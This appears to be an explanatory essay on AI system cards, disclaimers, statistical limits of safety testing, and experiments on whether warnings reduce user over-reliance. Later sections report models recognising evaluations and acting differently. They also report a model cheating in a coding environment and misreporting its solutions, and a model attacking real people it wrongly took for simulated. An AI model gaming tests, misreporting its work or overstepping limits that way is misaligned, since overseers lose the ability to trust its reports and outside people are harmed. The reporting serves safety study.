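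Users are less likely to overlook a restriction inside the product than a rule on another page. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy that requires the model to ask for the user's approval before certain actions, including some purchases and messages. Because the request appears just before the action, it can prevent a mistaken purchase whatever the cause, including causes nobody has discovered.

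The policy offers only partial protection. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8 per cent of the time without the policy and 4.3 per cent with it. Its rate of data leaks hardly changed, going from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent with the policy. Approval requests help only if the model correctly identifies which actions need approval, and an undiscovered failure may affect that judgement too.

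### Length and readers

A statement deep in a system card can inform only people who read that far. At two minutes a page, the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take more than ten hours to read. The next card in the series also exceeds 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

Even committed readers skim system cards. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admits to skipping parts of the 319-page card and passing quickly over matters that had changed little since earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also concentrates on what is new after reviewing many of these documents. This is a sensible way to handle repetitive material, but a limitation that persists from one model to the next may get less attention each time.

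Specialists do study the cards closely. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others by OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, rather than the models themselves. Ordinary users may benefit from such work without opening a card, if journalists or employers pass on what matters. It is unclear how often that happens, or how many users read any part of a card themselves.

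In April 2025, Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre, Fortune reported. Google has since published much fuller documents for its leading models. The contents page of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists independent external testing and a section on whether the model recognises evaluations or deliberately underperforms in them.

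Some of its other cards refer readers to another model's card for limitations. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers them to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for more information. In Google DeepMind's (2026) July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, the "Known Limitations" section contains only a reference to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. The robotics model may well share that model's weaknesses, but a robot can fail in physical ways that a chatbot cannot, and a list of limitations written for a different kind of model is unlikely to cover those failures.

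### Half a million model cards

The leading companies write unusually detailed documents, but most published models come from smaller developers, who often share them on Hugging Face. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024. They searched each for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, then used GPT-4o to extract the individual risks. On a sample of 50 cards, its output matched human annotators' 90 per cent of the time.

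Only 14 per cent of the cards had a risk section. About 85 per cent of those sections contained no substantive information, usually because the developer had left the template's request for risk details in place. That leaves 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, that described any risks. Of all the risk sections, 96 per cent were exact duplicates of others. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with unique risk content.

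In October 2022, 17 per cent of cards had a risk section, and the share later fell. Rao and colleagues suggest that this happened because many newer models are modified versions of older ones, and their developers reuse the original text. A copied warning can't describe a failure that the modification introduced, even if it is accurate about the original model.

Many of the remaining risks were too vague to help anyone. In one card, the risk was that the model "makes mistakes", and in another, that it was "not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Other risks were precise, such as poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens. Some developers warned people not to rely solely on a model for urgent medical decisions, which serves the same purpose as a ban in a usage policy.

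Rao and colleagues then compared the risks in the cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based mainly on news reports. This is one of the few attempts to check developers' warnings against what later goes wrong. Limited capability and other technical failures made up 37 per cent of the risks in the cards and 24 per cent of the incidents. Malicious use made up only 4 per cent of the risks but 22 per cent of the incidents. Most of the malicious incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

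Developers therefore seem to have been reasonably alert to technical failures as a broad category, but much less alert to what people would do with their models. A scam is not strictly a failure mode, because the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. But the researchers' explanation, that human behaviour is hard to predict, applies equally to failures that emerge from unexpected use. Over-reliance and related problems made up only 0.6 per cent of the risks developers mentioned.

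Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a model that handles long texts badly, so the database probably exaggerates the share of malicious use. The comparison is also limited because the incidents mostly involve different systems from those on Hugging Face. The figures show which categories developers tend to neglect, but not how many developers failed to foresee a problem in their own model.

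### Fewer cautions in health answers

A user who never opens a system card may still see a caution in the answer itself, but these cautions have become rarer in medicine. Sonali Sharma and colleagues gave medical questions and images to successive generations of models and counted how often the replies included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not a doctor. The share fell from about 26 per cent among models from 2022 to about 1 per cent in 2025 for written questions, and from about 20 per cent in 2023 to about 1 per cent in 2025 for images.

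In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell reports a possible explanation from Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who did not take part in the study. Pataranutaporn suggested that companies competing for users may be leaving out disclaimers to win more trust, because people worry less about false advice when no disclaimer appears.

There are more generous explanations for models giving fewer medical warnings. Models have become better at medicine, and people can stop noticing a disclaimer attached to every answer. Developers also regard some caveats as a fault. In the Astra card, OpenAI counts it as progress that the model is less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" to its answers on sensitive subjects. Training that discourages unnecessary caveats might also remove useful ones, without anyone deciding to stop giving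 medical warnings.

Better models would justify fewer warnings only if their remaining errors were rare or harmless. ChatGPT Health's mistakes with true emergencies suggest that some were neither rare nor harmless. A medical disclaimer is imprecise because it uses the same wording for a mild cold as for chest pain. But unlike a general warning under the chat box, it alerts people that they are asking about a subject where mistakes matter.

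Google says that its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. In February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such disclaimer appeared when users first received medical advice. The disclaimers came below the summary in a smaller, lighter font. According to the Irish Examiner, which republished the article, Google did not deny this.

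Pataranutaporn told Gregory that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to think more critically, though whether users heed them is a question for experiments. Placement also matters, because a person who takes the first lines of a summary as the answer may never see a disclaimer further down.

An earlier Guardian investigation found dangerous errors in some of Google's health summaries. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026) reports that Google had already withdrawn several of them in January in response. Withdrawal protects people from errors that somebody has found and reported, but users still depended on the caution underneath the remaining summaries for any errors in those.

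## What can testing tell us about the failures it did not find?

A prominent, readable disclaimer can still fail to inform users about a particular chatbot, because its competitors carry one too. To tell users more, a developer needs evidence about the failures its tests missed. Statisticians have several ways to estimate what a search has missed, but these methods rely on assumptions that often don't hold in AI testing.

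### Why a universal warning is uninformative

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the sceptics' case precise. A reader starts with some odds that a product is unsafe, then multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the product is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is safe.

Suppose a small firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a chatbot is unsafe for its work. If every chatbot carries the same disclaimer, the firm would see it whether or not this one is safe, so reading it gives the firm no reason to change its estimate.

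This argument is sound, but it applies only to comparisons between chatbots. A newcomer can still learn something from a disclaimer about chatbots in general. The argument also doesn't show that the disclaimer is false or insincere.

In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described a similar situation, now known as the preface paradox. An author checks every claim in a book and has good reason to believe each one. The author also knows that careful books usually contain mistakes, and so writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

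Probability largely explains how a developer can trust each of its test results and still expect users to find new failures. If a book makes 500 claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, the author should expect about five errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that there are none is below 1 per cent. The developer's disclaimer is honest, but it resembles a preface admitting that a book probably contains errors. Almost any author could write that preface, so readers can't use it to choose between books.

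A preface that warns of errors would help readers if it varied with the book. If one author expected about five errors and another about 50, and both had good grounds, readers would know which book to check more carefully. The same applies to AI products. Suppose 60 per cent of unsafe chatbots, but only 15 per cent of safe ones, come with an admission that the developer skipped a certain test. An unsafe chatbot is then four times as likely as a safe one to carry the admission, so the firm's odds of danger rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or from 20 to 50 per cent. Anthropic made a statement of this kind when it moved its assessment of risk from "very low" to "low", since it could have left the rating unchanged.

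However, admissions also depend on how candid a developer is and how thoroughly it tests, since thorough testing finds more faults to admit. If careful companies make most of the admissions, the ratio could fall below 1, and a frank warning would be a reason for confidence. Test results are easier to interpret if the developer reports how many trials it ran and publishes both good and bad results.

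### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 test conversations and never sees a particular failure. The failure may not exist, or it may be too rare to have turned up. If it occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

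For 30,000 conversations, 3/n is 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would have caught at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, a billion conversations would contain 100,000 failures. (Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason.) To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, the developer would need to test three billion conversations without finding a failure.

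The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that testers recognise a failure when they see one.

Repeating a test can violate the first assumption. GPT-6 Astra never attacked a forbidden target in OpenAI's testing, but that result came from only two planted targets. Thousands of repeats would establish how the model treats those two but reveal much less about how it would treat a third.

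A mismatch between the tests and real use can be worse. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of homework and office tasks, in which a failure never occurs. In real use, 2 per cent of conversations are with people in emotional distress, and the model fails in 1 in 100 of those. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 5,000, twice the ceiling calculated from the trials, and a billion conversations would contain 200,000 failures. Running more homework and office tasks would lower the calculated ceiling without making it more accurate.

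In 1993, the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described a general limit on this kind of testing. They wrote about systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can show by testing alone that one system meets the target.

They also showed that a clean record is weak evidence for somebody who knows nothing else about a program. If the program has run for some time without failing, that person should give only about even odds that it will run as long again without failing. In a simple version of the calculation, the chance that the next m trials are all clean after n clean trials is about n/(n + m). After 30,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 30,000 are clean is about one half, and the chance that the next billion are clean is about 3 in 100,000.

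This limit matters most for failures so severe that even a few would be unacceptable. The woman pricing her lamp would be happy with a chatbot that got fees wrong once in 10,000 answers, but a hospital may not accept one that led patients to ignore an emergency at that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini recognised that people could use other evidence, such as how engineers had designed a system and how similar systems had performed, but they doubted that it could support claims of such extreme reliability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a similar mix of evidence. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It supports this with four weaker judgments that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular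 training it used, and its assessment of the finished models.

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a flaw. If Anthropic's experience with earlier models came partly from tests that those models recognised as tests, and the new models recognise them too, two of the four arguments could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Still, developers rarely grade their confidence about an undiscovered failure as Anthropic does here, and readers can compare this grade with the one in the next report.

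### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers looked for and did not find. In practice, tests of a large model find many failures, and their pattern gives some indication of what testers missed.

One method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen before:

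Chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

Suppose a developer has logged 2,000 failures and sorted them by type, and 60 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 60/2,000, or 3 per cent. This estimate comes from treating each logged failure in turn as if it were the next one. Sixty of the 2,000 would be of a type that doesn't appear among the other 1,999.

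If the product went on to fail a million times in use, about 30,000 of those failures would be of types missing from the log. They might all belong to one type or be spread over thousands, and the formula doesn't measure how serious they would be. It also assumes that the logged failures are a random sample of those that users will meet. A log made by professional testers probably isn't a random sample, because they are deliberately trying to break the model.

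The estimate also depends on how the developer defines a type of failure. Suppose 45 of the 60 single cases involve invented sources, each in a different subject, such as tax law or botany. If the developer groups these 45 as one type, only 15 types appear once and the estimate falls to 0.75 per cent. If it treats every failure as unique, the estimate rises to 100 per cent. Two developers' estimates are therefore comparable only if both sort failures in the same way, and a company could make its estimate look better by using broader categories, without changing the product.

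To estimate how many types remain, a developer can compare two independent searches. Makinson's author could do this by giving the book to two proofreaders. If they find mostly the same mistakes, few probably remain, but if their lists barely overlap, there are probably many more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. They call it capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

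Total ≈ (number found by the first team × number found by the second) ÷ number found by both

Suppose one team of testers finds 40 types of failure, another finds 50, and 20 types are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40. If it also found half of all the types that exist, its 50 types imply a total of 100, which matches the formula (40 × 50 ÷ 20). The teams found 70 different types between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

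This works only if the product stays the same between the searches and the teams match their lists correctly. The teams must also work independently, and the types of failure should be about equally easy to find. Testers tend to share training, tools and ideas about what might go wrong, so they find the same obvious failures and overlook the same obscure ones. The large overlap makes the estimated total too low.

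Suppose the product has 100 types of failure that appear in short conversations and 200 that appear only after weeks of use. If both teams hold only short conversations, they could get the results above and conclude that 30 types remain, when the true figure is 230. Neither team would have held a conversation as long as Allan Brooks's with ChatGPT, which lasted weeks. The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests medical questions and the other tests programming, they may find only five types in common, and the formula would put the total at 400.

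Anthropic's search for cases in which its models broke into outside systems shows how much the results of a search depend on where people look. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It had used AI agents to pick out the transcripts in which the model might have had internet access, but the agents missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it.

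Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The formula gives a total of four incidents, with none left to find, based on three from the original scan, four from the broad search and three in common. That result deserves little weight because the searches were not independent. The same company designed both and already knew about all four incidents when it began the broad search. Finding known incidents again is a useful check, but with only four, a search that caught each incident half the time would still find them all about once in 16 attempts. The breadth of the broad search is better evidence, since it covered many kinds of transcript that the company had not examined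 before.

### Forecasting a rare behaviour

All these methods treat each test as pass or fail. A model that passes may still have come close to failing, and developers can measure how close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such measurements to predict failures that had not yet appeared.

A language model's answers vary, so the same question can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour. A test that asks each question once will usually miss a behaviour with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Researchers can estimate this probability by asking the question many times. For one exact answer, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities that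 the model assigns to each word.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to produce the behaviour. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them rises, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These are 10^−8 and 10^−4, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The actual method takes logarithms twice, fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test, and extends that line to larger numbers of queries.

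The researchers generated large numbers of queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast the results of larger ones, then checked the forecasts. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Their method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

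If a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. That range is wide, but the forecast may still be enough to tell whether a failure will probably appear among a billion conversations or almost certainly won't.

Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions that businesses might give a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases, because the test has not yet revealed a problem.

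Small risks can also add up without any query being especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent. A developer that looked only for queries that reliably produce harmful answers would find none.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries came from the same mix as those in real use, and they made forecasts only for samples up to a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries but have not checked it at that scale. Somebody must also name the behaviour in advance so that researchers can measure its probability. The method could therefore help with an untested failure such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, but not with one that nobody has imagined.

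### Models that suspect a test

Every estimate so far assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. That assumption has become harder to defend because recent models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were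 reading it. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model does act on it in its system card for Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's audits, and another model scored them. In 43 per cent, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32 and 36 per cent.

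But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Suspecting a test might have made the model behave better, worse, or just differently. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may notice tests but should behave the same way regardless, so the size of the change matters more than how often the model suspects a test.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model never fails when it identifies a conversation as a test, and that it does so in 96 per cent of trials but never in real use. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 1,200 would be informative, and the rule of three would put the ceiling on the failure rate at 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 10,000. A billion conversations could then contain 2.5 million failures instead of 100,000. If the model changed its behaviour in only 43 per cent of trials, the ceiling would be about 1 in 5,700. The 96 per cent case is deliberately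 extreme, but no developer can rule out an intermediate effect without measuring how test recognition affects the model's behaviour.

One small experiment measured how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a programming environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the gap for Fable 5.2 were typical, though, a company that relied on the lower figure would expect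 70 cases of cheating in 1,000 similar tasks and get about 340.

The same post gives a reason to doubt that testers always recognise a failure. Fable 5.2 rarely appeared to cheat in most of peralice's other environments, and when the automatic grader marked some of its work as cheating, the grader at first seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, so a reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have recorded no cheating.

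Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a security test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

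Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the models in these cases would have behaved well if they had known the people were real. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

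Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower a measured failure rate, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct it. Developers could follow peralice's approach and compare the same tasks with and without signs of a test, then publish both rates. They could also study conversations with real users, as OpenAI does when it searches them for signs of distress. But developers can collect those conversations only after release, too late for a warning at launch.

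## Do warnings change how far people rely on chatbots?

Even a warning based on good evidence helps only if it changes how people use the chatbot's answers. Researchers have tested this by showing warnings to some people but not others and comparing how the two groups use the chatbot's advice.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but few measured whether people became sceptical or tried to check, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear why. People may not have believed it, may have believed it but not bothered to check, or may have checked and missed the error. In the last case, a more forceful warning would not have helped.

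### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports the most direct test of the familiar disclaimer. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student saw a message, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Randomly chosen students also saw the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

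Students without the warning changed their diagnosis 15.3 per cent of the time, and students with it 15.9 per cent. Both groups gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give an adviser in such experiments, and the researchers suspect this left the warning little room to reduce their reliance further.

The title overstates the result. The margin of error is so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of a student changing diagnosis, or more than doubled them. The researchers also made every case ambiguous, with signs of both illnesses, so the experiment could measure only how willing students were to take advice, not whether the warning helped them reject bad advice.

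A disclaimer may have worked better in a Canadian university course on databases. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024) gave 199 students a tutor built on GPT-4. Each student answered a question alone and could then revise the answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to verify the information.

The tutor handled this question badly, and after using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 yet became more confident in their answers. Those who saw the reminder lost 0.05 marks, while the others lost 0.14. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6 times in 100 if the reminder had no effect. Students who saw the reminder also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, perhaps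 because they were explaining their own reasoning.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar reminder on 400 people online. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. On the logic questions, the researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong about half the time.

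When the advice on a logic question differed from their own answer, people without the reminder switched to it 66 per cent of the time if it was right and 56 per cent if it was wrong. With the reminder, they switched 71 per cent of the time if it was right and 44 per cent if it was wrong. The ratio of good switches to bad ones, which the researchers used to measure appropriate reliance, rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

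This is the best result for a blanket disclaimer in any of these experiments, but it is fragile. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the estimation task. The researchers tested three interventions and compared each with the control group on four versions of the ratio, one for logic and three for estimation. Only one of these 12 comparisons was significant. If no intervention worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

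With the reminder, people made better use of the advice on logic questions but did not rate it as significantly less accurate. If anything, this suggests that the reminder changed behaviour more readily than awareness, though Blanchard and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that warnings do the opposite.

### A warning that names the failure

If general warnings are weak because they are vague, a label that names a failure should work better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a dispute from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

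One group saw no label. A second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group also read that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

The researchers reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two labels that described sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 and trust in its performance by 0.11. These labels also made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again.

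The labels changed people's view of their own conduct much less. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09, which could easily be chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed. People felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot with a label as without one.

The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth detecting, and the margins of error for people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.20. The researchers also recorded what people said they should do, but did not check who apologised.

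Still, this result weakens the case for the warning OpenAI could have given in April 2025, that it had not tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy. An admission in the release notes would probably have had even less effect than the labels in this experiment, which were far more explicit and which people saw while an earlier version of GPT-4o was flattering them.

Other researchers have also found that warnings can change people's opinion of AI without reducing its influence on them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Spearing and others warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the effect of particular false claims on their reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work on political discussions in which labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident.

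### Telling people where a system fails

A sycophancy label applies to the whole conversation, so it does not help anyone decide which replies to discount. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in descriptions that help people tell good answers from bad ones. In experiments from 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail. Across three subject areas, the descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

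Those experiments involved AI-assisted tasks rather than open conversations, so the benefit may not carry over fully to chatbots. But there is good reason to expect some benefit, because people are bad at guessing on their own where a chatbot will fail. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, whose first answer was wrong half the time. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This helped when the answer was wrong but hurt when it was right, and it slightly lowered their accuracy overall.

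A description based on evidence could replace that guesswork. For example, if the lamp seller knew that a chatbot often gave out-of-date prices, she might check its figures for marketplace fees but accept its advice on photographing the lamp. However, somebody has to find the pattern first, as with the precise statements in system cards.

### Doubt inside the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. If the model is less confident when it is wrong, expressing doubt could in principle protect people even from failures nobody has found yet.

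The wording of a chatbot's answer strongly affects how far people rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested dozens of phrases in a trivia task where people could use the model's answer or look it up themselves. Participants relied on the answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 84 per cent of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". Changing "I'm pretty sure it's" to "I'm quite sure it's" raised reliance from 52 to 92 per cent.

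*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues point out that people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

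In that experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues added phrases expressing doubt to right and wrong answers at random. People may therefore have become more accurate simply by relying less on a system that was often wrong. If a system were almost always right, the same phrases could make its users less accurate.

The benefit of expressing doubt therefore depends on how well the uncertainty a model expresses matches its errors. By the time of these 2024 experiments, several research teams had found that the match was poor. Blanchard and colleagues cite later work by Steyvers and others (2025), who adjusted the wording of a model's explanations to match its internal confidence. This change narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it actually was.

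Even when a model's expressed doubt closely matches its internal uncertainty, this helps only if the model has some internal sign that it may be wrong. A confidently wrong answer would include no expression of doubt. Undiscovered failures may often be like this, since users and testers are more likely to investigate answers that sound unsure.

Developers could show a confidence score beside the answer instead, but people interpret such scores in different ways. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about possible designs. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. For someone like her, a confidence score could increase over-reliance.

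Warren and colleagues then tested several confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had small effects on how people judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed had varied the topic in this way, so the result begins to fill a gap. But it concerns people's impressions and does not show whether they went on to check the medical answers.

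### Making it easier to check

People who are warned to check a chatbot's answers can do so more easily if the answers link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. Its answers were sometimes wrong, and came with or without an explanation and links.

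The table compares their results with those from Bo, Wan and Anderson's logic questions. For the logic questions, "followed" means that people switched from their own answer to the chatbot's. For the factual questions, it means that their final answer matched the chatbot's, which could happen by coincidence.

| Task | What people saw | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
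| Logic | Ordinary advice | 56% | 66% |
| Logic | Advice with a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Logic | Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Logic | Advice that only implied the answer | 37% | 58% |
| Factual | Answer only | 78% | 67% |
| Factual | Answer with sources | 68% | 73% |
| Factual | Answer with an explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Factual | Answer with an explanation and sources | 77% | 80% |

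Explanations made people follow the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it less often when it was wrong and more often when it was right. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer each made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people less likely to follow correct advice, although those declines could be due to chance.

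Even when answers came with links to sources and no explanation, people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. More than half the participants, 189 of 308, never clicked a link. When an answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one 37 per cent of the time if they clicked a link and 24 per cent if they didn't. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

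Explanations that contradicted themselves also helped people catch errors. In one explanation, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83 per cent when it was consistent.

The researchers prepared these answers in the summer of 2024, when ChatGPT gave no sources for their questions even with browsing switched on. They took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them genuine and mostly accurate. Links are now common in chatbots' answers, and a bad one could make a false answer more convincing. Warren and colleagues note that chatbots can misrepresent a source or invent one.

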